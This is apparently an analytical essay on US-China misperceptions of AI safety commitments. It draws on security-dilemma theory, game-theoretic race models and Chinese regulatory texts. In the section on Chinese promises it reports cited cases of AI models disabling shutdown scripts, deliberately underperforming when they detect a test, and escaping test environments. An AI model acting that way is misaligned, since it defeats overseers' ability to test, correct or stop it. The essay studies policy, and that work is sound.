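# How the United States and China misread each other's AI safety commitments

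## What counts as a safety commitment, and as a misreading of one

At the end of September 2026 the United States and China announced that their governments would hold talks on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence, but they gave the talks different names. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its list of outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

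The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. Governments and companies in both countries have publicly promised to keep these systems from doing serious harm, but each side doubts the other's promises. Washington often takes Chinese safety policy for speech control or diplomacy, while Beijing often takes American proposals for corporate self-interest or containment, the Chinese term for an American policy of holding back China's rise. Some of these doubts rest on good evidence and some on mistakes, which can be harmful. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects leaders who know nothing of the other side's testing to assume that it has given up on safety to win a race.

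### Kinds of commitment

A safety commitment is a public promise by a state or a company to limit, test or control AI systems because of the harm they could do. Much of what people cite as evidence that a country takes AI safety seriously does not meet this definition. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from officials, scientists and company heads in both countries, many of which express alarm without promising anything. For example, scientists at Peking University warned that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in AI's abilities, would by default end in catastrophe, and Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that a powerful AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole. The September 2026 dialogue is not a safety commitment either, because an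 agreement to talk does not limit, test or control any system, though the dialogue is a place to explain such commitments.

What remains falls into four kinds, which differ mainly in who can go back on them and at what price.

- **Binding law.** A company that wants to launch a model legally in China must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and meet its standards, as Alex Colville explains in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, the largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks.
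- **Government frameworks.** Here a government sets out aims and principles without attaching penalties. China has one in English under the title *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which SESEC republished (2025). The US AI Safety Institute, then a new federal body, published a strategic vision in 2024 in which it undertook to lead an international network on the science of AI safety.
- **Voluntary company pledges.** In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei among them, signed a pledge that included a system for testing their models. Seven American companies, among them OpenAI and Google, had given the White House voluntary commitments in July 2023, and these too included testing before release.
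- **Joint statements by leaders.** In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that nuclear weapons must always stay under human control, a consensus that Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, treat as the foundation for further talks on military AI.

These kinds are not sharply distinct. By Colville's count, ten of the seventeen companies behind the voluntary December 2024 pledge also contributed to the Chinese national standards on generative AI. A legal text can also be less binding than its wording suggests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published an English translation of one of those standards as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), cautioned that fierce competition in the Chinese industry makes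 it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures.

### When a belief is a misperception

A misperception is a belief about the other side that differs from what the available evidence supports. A belief about an AI safety promise can be checked against what the other side intended, what it did, and what it was able to do, and it may be right about one of these and wrong about another. Xiao and colleagues warn that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments may find it hard to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack. Suppose an AI agent built in one country breaks into computers in the other because of a fault. An official in the second country who says "their system broke in" is right about the act. If he adds that their government ordered it, he is wrong about the intention. Perhaps nobody outside the company that built the agent knows whether the first country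 was able to prevent the break-in.

Acts leave evidence such as a filing with a regulator or a published test result, but the evidence for intentions is mostly statements worded for an audience.

Because the definition depends on evidence instead of truth, a careful belief can turn out false without having been a misperception. A belief from 2024 should therefore be judged by what an observer could have known in 2024. The definition also covers overconfidence, so someone who treats a guess about Beijing's motives as settled fact has misread the evidence even if the guess later proves right.

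President Donald Trump's remarks around the September summit are a useful test of what counts as a misreading. Beforehand he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also", according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The second remark is a claim about China's intentions, and the public record does not support it. Xi said publicly at the White House that AI should always remain under human control, and neither government's published list of outcomes contains a limit on anyone's AI development. The record does not refute the claim either, since a government that hoped to slow a rival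 through safety talks would be unlikely to say so.

It is also possible that Trump did not believe what he told the reporters. A politician who misdescribes a rival to please voters has misrepresented it rather than misread it, and better information would not change what he says. Observers may be unable to tell a deliberate falsehood from a sincere mistake for a long time.

Disagreeing with a commitment is also different from misreading it. The Chinese standard puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. An American who reads the list and finds it repugnant has still understood it. Sheehan, who thinks Americans could learn from the mechanisms of Chinese AI regulation, grants that many parts of it run directly against American values on free speech. On such points, a fuller account of Chinese policy may harden American opposition, and that should not be counted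 as a failure of understanding.

An official who does not know whether Chinese laboratories test for dangerous capabilities lacks information, but he has not yet misread anything. He does so when he assumes the worst and forgets that it is an assumption. Sheehan calls it understandable that leaders without information assume the worst, but he also says that people often wildly misunderstand the other country's regulatory mechanisms from afar. The second point is a stronger criticism because many of the rules are public, at least in Chinese. CSET's English version of the final standard is dated thirteen months after the Chinese authorities issued the text.

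Finally, two governments can use different words on purpose. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compares the readouts (each government's own published account) of an earlier Trump–Xi summit, in May 2026. Both governments claimed "strategic stability", but Washington used the term to promote deals, while Beijing used it to promote a doctrine. Liu calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity". If each government knows that the other means something else, neither has misread the other.

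The two names for the AI dialogue look like a similar case. Asked about "super intelligence", a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respects the American side's choice of term, according to Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), so Beijing had plainly noticed the difference. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson calling it an American choice. The White House may have mistaken politeness for agreement, or Xi may have agreed and his officials kept the old term anyway, but the published statements do not show which.

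### Four questions about a promise

People who say that they distrust a safety commitment may have any of four questions in mind:

1. Is the promise sincere?
2. Can the promiser carry it out?
3. Does the promiser keep it?
4. Whose interests does it serve?

These questions are separate, and many arguments about China and the United States go wrong by treating an answer to one as an answer to another. Colville's case against reading much into the December 2024 pledge, for example, is largely about interests. He regards "AI safety and security" in the pledge as a Party-led project that puts the regime's political security first. He may well be right, but that would not show that the companies were insincere about testing their models or that they have failed to test them. Sheehan expects each country to act on AI risk only where it thinks its own national security requires it, regardless of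 what the other does. On that view, a promise is most likely to last if it serves the interests of whoever made it.

The second question covers knowledge as well as authority. A ministry may have full authority over its companies and still not know how to test a model for the ability to design a pathogen or evade its operators. Sheehan thinks talks can help reveal this knowledge, because a long technical conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought about a risk. He does not expect American officials to take it on trust that their Chinese counterparts treat a risk "very seriously".

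Whether a promise is kept is, in some cases, the easiest of the four to check. The Chinese standard requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs to be free of all 31 listed risks, and anyone with access to the model and the test method can do the count. Colville ran a simpler test, asking three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek returned stock statements about the government's work for ethnic cultures, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes and praised official efforts. These answers are decent evidence that the companies apply the state's speech rules, though unevenly. They are not evidence of whether the companies test for catastrophic risks, which is a separate promise, and a reader who judges Chinese AI safety as a whole by them confuses the two.

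### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so an English translator has to choose. In a note to its translation of a Chinese standard, CSET defines safety as preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and security as preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage. The standard came with its own English title, which used "security". CSET's translators changed this to "safety" and used that word in most of the text, reasoning that the standard mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems.

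Translators can differ widely, even on the heading of the appendix that lists the 31 risks. CSET translates it as "main safety risks", and Colville as "Main Safety and Security Risks". Wasil and Durgin use "main security risks" for the matching list in the February 2024 technical document, on which the drafters built the standard.

The translation of the title affects what an English reader expects to find. An American official who sees "AI security requirements" on a Chinese document will probably think of a state protecting itself. If the title says "AI safety requirements", the official is more likely to think of what Western laboratories mean by the phrase, which includes systems that escape human control. The 2024 document covers both concerns. It tells companies to be cautious with models able to deceive humans or replicate themselves, and it lists content that incites the subversion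 of state power among the main risks. In Chinese, both are matters of *anquan*.

Colville and CSET in effect disagree about the same standard, and each can find support in it. Political content heads the list of risks, and the drafters wrote that they were primarily concerned with services able to shape public opinion or mobilise society. But the standard also has rules on hidden backdoors in models, copyright, and consent for the use of personal data. CSET's reason for using "safety" is defensible from the viewpoint of a Chinese regulator, who would see a chatbot that produces forbidden political speech as malfunctioning. Few American readers would guess that the word covers this, so it is better to judge the standard by its list of risks.

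Chinese institutions also translate *anquan* inconsistently. The companies in the December 2024 pledge avoided choosing between "safety" and "security" by writing "safety and security" in English where the Chinese title has *anquan* once. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* uses both words, and its first principle for "AI safety governance" is a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security".

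Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI, meaning unofficial talks between experts who have access to their governments but do not represent them. According to Brookings (2025), participants soon found that the lack of shared definitions kept them from understanding each other's views precisely. They wrote a joint glossary, which came out in August 2024. At a session in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each then wrote its own definition of nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Separate definitions are arguably more useful than agreed ones, which can hide where the two sides disagree. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that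 the aim was to understand "why we define things differently".

### Whose belief it is

"Washington thinks" and "Beijing believes" are shorthand for leaders, officials, analysts, company heads and the public, who often disagree. Influential Americans have described China differently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", while Trump said in September 2026 that China wanted to stop American progress. Averaging their views would produce one that neither holds. Analysts disagree too. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers in the December 2024 pledge, and Colville wrote his article partly to dispute that.

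Each group's statements also need to be interpreted differently. A president's beliefs can change policy overnight, but he speaks to voters and the rival country at the same time. A foreign ministry spokesperson delivers an agreed line, so her words are good evidence of the government's position but not of what anyone in it privately thinks. Analysts read the documents but don't make policy. Company heads know the technology but have a commercial stake in how governments regulate it. Most members of the public never make a recorded statement on the subject, so only surveys can show what they think.

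This limits what collections of quotations can show. Wasil and Durgin found that experts in both countries worry about AI systems that escape human control, but they had searched for statements acknowledging such risks, and they say that they aimed to illustrate and used only public sources. Their quotations show that the worry exists on both sides, in some cases close to government, but not how common it is or whether the leaders share it. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, reports from personal experience that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading. But people who keep attending meetings between the two sides are probably more worried about AI than colleagues who don't, and neither government has to listen to them.

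## How one side's precaution becomes the other side's threat

According to Xiao Qian, many experts in both countries worry about the same dangers from AI. The theory of the security dilemma explains why even governments that share these worries may fear each other's precautions.

The political scientist John Herz set out this idea in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry that others will attack or dominate them. They gather power to be safe, which makes their neighbours feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, they keep gathering power even if none of them is aggressive.

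*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares security between states with security inside one. A householder can put bars on his windows without threatening anyone but burglars. But a state that builds a navy to protect its merchant ships can also use it to raid coasts and stop other countries' trade. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald explained British policy on naval disarmament to the Japanese by saying that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis argues that the problem was the policy's effects, whatever the British wanted.

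A security dilemma can therefore arise without misperception. Even if two governments understand each other perfectly, neither may be able to protect itself without making the other less safe. Misperception makes the dilemma worse, and how much worse depends partly on the weapons involved.

### Jervis's two variables, applied to AI

One variable is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis asks whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on attack, which matters most for arms races, and whether it is better to strike first, which matters most for crises.

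The other variable is whether an observer can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fixed fort can stop an army but can't be used to invade, while mobile heavy guns are especially useful to a state that plans to break through forts. When the difference is visible, a peaceful state can arm itself in ways an aggressor would not, and other peaceful states can recognise that it is peaceful.

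The two variables give four possible worlds. If offence has the advantage and looks the same as defence, Jervis calls the world "doubly dangerous", because peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to use them first. He thinks Europe before 1914 came close to this. If defence has the advantage and looks different from offence, the world is "doubly stable". States are still fairly safe when defence has the advantage but looks like offence, and they at least get a warning when offence has the advantage but looks different from defence.

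Some AI tools search software for security flaws. A government can use such a tool to find and repair flaws in its own hospitals and power stations, or to find flaws in another country's and break in. The search is the same in both cases, so owning the tool reveals little about a government's plans. How the government handles the flaws it finds reveals more. If it reports a flaw to the software's maker, everyone who installs the repair becomes safer, including the rival. A flaw kept secret is more like the concealed knives that Jervis mentions, which depend on surprise and are mainly useful for attack. But the rival can count only the reported flaws, not the secret ones.

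It is harder to say whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. The defender can run the tool first, on code that an attacker may never see, but has to repair every serious flaw, while the attacker may need only one. Timing may be the greater worry, because whoever knows about a secret flaw has a reason to use it before someone repairs it. Jervis makes the same point about missiles and bombers that an enemy could easily destroy in their bases.

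Secret evaluations are a second case. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone design a pathogen has to test it, and has good reasons not to publish the results. A rival that hears only that a state laboratory is testing AI on pathogens will probably suspect weapons research, and some of the work may well overlap with it. Jervis describes a similar problem with submarines. To be confident that its nuclear missile submarines are safe, a state has to study how an enemy might find them. The same research may teach it how to find the enemy's submarines. Giving up the research would reassure the enemy but leave the state knowing less about its own weaknesses.

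Limiting advanced chip sales to a rival, unlike repairing one's own power station, works only by holding the rival back. Jervis considers the security dilemma almost insoluble once statesmen believe that their own security requires threatening others. That may be too strong for chip limits, which are not an attack and can be loosened. But the same chips can run military software and shopping assistants, so a Chinese official cannot tell from an export rule alone which Washington wants to stop.

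Leaders also act on what they believe about a technology, and they can be wrong. Before 1914 most leaders thought offence had a large advantage. In the war, trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, and Jervis concludes that Europe could have had the safest of the worlds he describes if its leaders had understood their own weapons. Nobody yet knows whether AI favours attack or defence overall, and the answer may differ between computer networks and biology. A government that expects the first country with a superior AI to win everything will behave as if offence had the advantage, whether or not it does.

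### A game with two states

A simple game shows how beliefs about a rival can decide the outcome. Suppose two states each choose to restrain their AI programmes or to race, without seeing the other's choice beforehand. The invented numbers below are the value of each outcome to the state choosing.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 3 | 1 |

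Each state does best when both show restraint and worst when it alone does. Jervis finds the same ranking in Rousseau's Stag Hunt, where hunters who cooperate can trap a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing.

Suppose this state believes the other will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, because it brings 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Racing brings 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, so it is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p is at least 2p + 1, which means p must be at least 0.5.

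Now suppose the true chance is 0.7. Restraint would be worth 2.8 and racing 2.4, so the state should choose restraint. But it believes the chance is 0.4, so it calculates that restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, and it races. The false belief alone accounts for the mistake, because the state's arithmetic is correct and it would have preferred mutual restraint. The mistake may also be hard to discover afterwards. If the other state sees its rival racing, it may lower its own estimate and race too, leaving each state with 1 instead of the 4 it could have had. The first state's estimate of 0.4 will then look too high.

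Trusting too much can reduce a state's payoff just as much as trusting too little. If the chance that the other side will show restraint is 0.3 but the state believes it is 0.6, the state restrains itself and gets 1.2 on average, when racing would have brought 1.6.

The threshold for restraint depends on the payoffs. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly, and in the game being exploited means receiving 0 for restraining alone. If that payoff were half a point, the threshold would fall to one third, and the state that sees a 0.4 chance that the other will restrain would itself restrain, although its belief is no more accurate than before. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead, while supporters thought this would make catastrophe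 "all but certain". The two groups could have agreed completely about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, while restraint is still worth 4p. Racing is better by 1 at every value of p, so even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. The game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma, and better information about the rival's intentions would not make restraint the better choice.

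This holds only if the states play once. Jervis points out that if play continues indefinitely, the Prisoner's Dilemma can be treated much like the Stag Hunt. Suppose the rival shows restraint until the other state races, then races in every later round. A state that races first gains 1 point in that round (5 instead of 4) but loses 3 in every later round (1 instead of 4). Restraint then does at least as well as racing if, after each round, the chance of another is at least one in four. Even with the worse payoffs, someone can therefore hope for restraint if they expect the AI competition to last for decades, but not if they expect a single decisive victory.

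### Two explanations of the same race

The two versions of the game match two theories of why states become hostile. In the spiral model, a term Jervis coined, both states are in the Stag Hunt, and they race because each mistakes the other's fear for aggression. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, describes the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation because it shows how states that want only security can still compete. If the spiral model is right, the sensible policy is to reassure the other side. In the deterrence model, at least one state is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its aims really conflict with the other's, and it will exploit restraint, so the sensible policy is to be strong enough to deter it.

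Conciliation and toughness can each do great harm when used on the wrong kind of rival. Jervis argues that the British were inclined to think Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy was well designed for a Germany that wanted to keep the peace, but he writes that with the Germany that existed it "helped destroy Europe". A tough policy towards a frightened rival, on the other hand, confirms its fears.

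The same conduct fits both models. A state in the Stag Hunt races if it puts p at 0.4, and a state in the Prisoner's Dilemma races at any p. The two may also make identical statements, because each does better if its rival restrains itself and so has a reason to speak warmly of mutual restraint. If Beijing calls for international rules on AI while Chinese laboratories work at full speed, it may sincerely want the rules and fear falling behind until it gets them, or it may hope the rules will slow the Americans down. Trump's remark about China wanting to stop American progress was a deterrence reading, which assumes the second motive. A Chinese observer has to choose between the same two explanations when Americans propose safety standards and American companies go on racing.

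The two kinds of state behave differently only when they expect the rival to show restraint. If each sees a 90% chance of that (p = 0.9), the state in the Stag Hunt restrains itself, while the state in the Prisoner's Dilemma races. A rival's behavior is therefore the best evidence of its aims when it has little to fear, which is rare between governments that distrust each other.

### Why the estimate tends to be too low

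If mistakes about p were random, governments would trust too much as often as too little. Jervis describes several habits of thought that make too little trust more likely, although the British case shows that governments sometimes trust too much.

The most important cause is a failure of empathy. A government knows that its own arms are for defence and assumes that everybody else knows it too. When another state objects, the government concludes that only an aggressor would mind. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told a Senate committee that the treaty founding NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the Biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally agreed and compared the treaty to a law against burglary. Neither man considered that the Soviet government might simply be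 afraid. In the same way, an American official who regards chip limits as an obvious precaution may take Chinese protests as a sign of military plans. A Chinese official who regards control of political speech as an ordinary part of *anquan* may take American criticism of it as hostility to the Chinese state.

States also underestimate how much they threaten others, so they are too quick to judge a rival's arms excessive. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers and the United States insisted on 60. The Japanese spokesman said that his people would take the American demand as an attempt to keep open the possibility of attack. Such an inference is sometimes correct. In January 1939 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had good reason to ask what Germany could want with more weapons when it was already too strong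 for anyone to attack successfully.

Officials sometimes don't consider mutual restraint. A 1903 British army memorandum on the case for a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan discussed what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It left out the possibility that neither would, which Jervis notes strongly biased the analysis. This is like removing the box with the 4 from the game above. An AI strategy paper that compares only winning the race with losing it also leaves out mutual restraint.

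A state that already regards another as an adversary reacts faster and more strongly to ambiguous signs. Suspicion can also be self-fulfilling. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who says he doubts the others gives them a reason to doubt him.

### How trust can recover

Views of an adversary's motives can also become more favorable. Jervis cites a study from the mid-1970s in which 36 percent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

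Scholars disagree about whether governments can produce such a change deliberately. The historian Herbert Butterfield, who developed an idea very similar to Herz's at about the same time, argued in 1951 that leaders and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming mutual suspicion. *To Put Oneself into the Other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz, recounts Butterfield's argument. Offensive realists are similarly pessimistic and hold that states are compelled to assume the worst about each other.

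Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, gave a more hopeful answer in a mathematical model of reassurance. In the model, some states are trustworthy and others are not, and no state can directly see which kind it is facing. But a state can send a costly signal by making a concession that would hurt it if the other side took advantage. This should make the other side trust it more if an untrustworthy state would not have been willing to take the same risk. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He discussed this result in relation to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested the model in laboratory experiments and found that signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted.

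The payoffs used earlier show that his condition is hard to meet. If a concession persuades the rival to restrain, a state in the Stag Hunt also restrains and gets 4 instead of 1, while a state in the Prisoner's Dilemma races and gets 5 instead of 1. The untrustworthy state therefore gains more from being believed, and it would accept any loss that the trustworthy one would accept. A concession can distinguish the two only if it harms the untrustworthy state more. Admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre might do this, because they would make it harder to race in secret, and a state with no such plans would lose less by letting them in.

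Jervis argues that inspection can relieve immediate fears and give warning of later danger, though it cannot guarantee that a state will stay peaceful. He also suggests dividing one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can check what the other did before going further and loses little if the other cheats. For AI, two governments might exchange a test method before discussing limits on training.

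### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

Governments have to guess at a rival's abilities as well as its intentions, and better information about abilities does not always make them safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that all want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

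A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum skill level, μ, is high, skill counts for more and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

As one would expect, the danger grows with enmity and falls as skill becomes more important. The effect of information is stranger. The model has three cases, in which the teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

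| Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing only their own is safer than knowing everyone's, except in the third row, where enmity and the weight of skill are both low. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so a disaster is likely only if the strongest team is still weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, which can happen even between strong teams.

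Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model, rivals whose capabilities are revealed may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead makes victory very likely. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in such highly decisive races.

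Ignorance of a rival's abilities can itself start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American uncertainty about Germany's atomic bomb program was one reason the Manhattan Project put development ahead of safety. Albert Einstein later wrote that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

Rivals do not always rush to use a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a model in which a state that is behind waits to use it until it catches up with the leader, provided that the two are only moderately hostile or the state behind is not very capable. An American supporter of chip limits might find this somewhat reassuring.

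In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the players know how much enmity there is and are uncertain only about capability, so the results don't support hiding how carefully one tests one's systems. In practice, though, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because the result of a dangerous-capability test shows both how capable the model is and how seriously its maker takes the danger. Governments might do best to share their testing methods and keep the scores private. But the *ai race* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum warns that wide awareness of the finding about ignorance might encourage rival teams to be secretive, which would make trust harder to build. It adds that public talk of a winner-take-all race is likely to hinder cooperation.

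### Companies, customers and railways

A critic may object that this theory was made for armies, while most advanced AI comes from companies that want customers. An American can benefit from using a better Chinese model, but not from a better Chinese missile. Part of Jervis's article supports the objection. He observes that a new transport route alarms other states more if it has no commercial value, because only a military purpose remains. A data centre with paying customers has an innocent explanation. Commercial gains should also keep what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity low, since everyone else still gets some value from a rival's success.

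But railways carried goods and passengers as well as troops, and in the late nineteenth century they still became the subject of many diplomatic notes and much intelligence work, because they changed what countries could defend and attack. When Britain and Russia were dividing Persia into spheres of influence, Russia sought assurances that Britain would not build threatening lines in the British sphere. A commercial use makes a peaceful purpose believable, but it doesn't prevent a hostile one later. It also makes defensive and offensive preparations harder to tell apart, and Jervis thinks a clear difference between them would nearly abolish the security dilemma. The United States and China can't rely on trade to keep the peace either, since the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War.

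The objection is right about one source of the hurry. A company may release a model early to beat a competitor in the same city, with no thought of the other country. Neither reassurance nor strength from abroad would slow it down. An American who mistakes Chinese companies' haste for Beijing's strategy will set p too low, as will a Chinese observer who mistakes Silicon Valley's haste for Washington's strategy. The haste could be dangerous even if nobody misread it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams raises the risk of disaster whether all the teams' capabilities are known or none are, and a race among companies has many more teams than a race between two governments.

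## How Washington judges China's safety commitments

China has published a lot that could help Americans estimate how likely it is to restrain its AI programme, but many people in Washington give this material little weight. They offer five main reasons: "safety" in China means censorship, the safety institutions are for show, nobody enforces the rules, the diplomacy is a bid for influence, and Chinese models are themselves the danger. Officials, analysts and market researchers, some of them outside the United States, make these arguments.

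### What China has promised

China's binding rules on generative AI mostly concern what reaches the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values," prevent discrimination, and respect privacy and intellectual property. They also forbid content that incites the subversion of state power. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The Measures exempt anyone who develops AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a dangerous model that a laboratory keeps internal.

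The national standard with the 31 risks, in force since November 2025, sets out how companies should check their models. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month, according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the broader *AI Safety Governance Framework* under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and has revised it every year. The 2024 edition already included the possibility that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. It also introduced principles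 for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this edition a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately underperformed when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems. It calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risks, but the same paragraph makes AI innovation and development the "first priority".

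According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the pledge that seventeen companies signed in December 2024 closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul that May. Chinese companies renewed the pledge in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not join the second round.

China has also created two institutions. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, is a network of existing Chinese institutes that describes itself abroad as China's version of an AI safety institute. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an international body based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, when Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the details and timelines vague. China launched it a year later at a conference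 where Xi Jinping gave the keynote. Like the September 2026 dialogue, these institutions are not safety commitments themselves, but either could help China make or keep such commitments.

### Safety as a word for censorship

Alex Colville argues that Chinese AI safety puts the Party's political security first. His main evidence is a set of sample test questions. A body that played a key role in drafting the national standard helped write them. In the questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research and public art count as possible terrorism. Colville put one of the questions, about democratisation in Taiwan, to the chatbot made by Zhipu, a company that regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety. The chatbot answered that no such process existed.

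The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) similarly cites research showing that political requirements make up a growing part of China's technical standards for generative AI. Colville adds that AI which helps authoritarian governments manage public opinion is itself one of the catastrophic risks that Western safety researchers worry about.

The evidence is strong that political control comes first in the standard, but "safety" in Chinese policy also covers risks that have little to do with political speech. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a regulation on emotional AI companions that requires parental consent for children under 14 and bans virtual partners for all minors. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.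 In it, they tell developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, as The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports.

Framework 3.0 lists "certain countries" that use export controls to cut off chips and software among the dangers to AI supply chains. This describes US policy. The risk fits neither the American idea of safety nor the idea of censorship, but in Chinese it is also a matter of *anquan*.

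Colville also notes that two scientists who contributed to the standard had written a paper on international AI safety with Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie analysts whose optimism he disputes. He takes their involvement in both as a sign that the standard reflects what Chinese experts really mean by safety. But the scientists could just as easily have worked on the standard because the state requires such work, and on the paper because they care about international AI safety.

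It is less clear how much the Chinese state cares about the risk of humans losing control of advanced AI. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged this risk in a report but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI. The ranking casts some doubt on the claim that Beijing has fully adopted Western worries about AI, though many American experts share the think tank's view.

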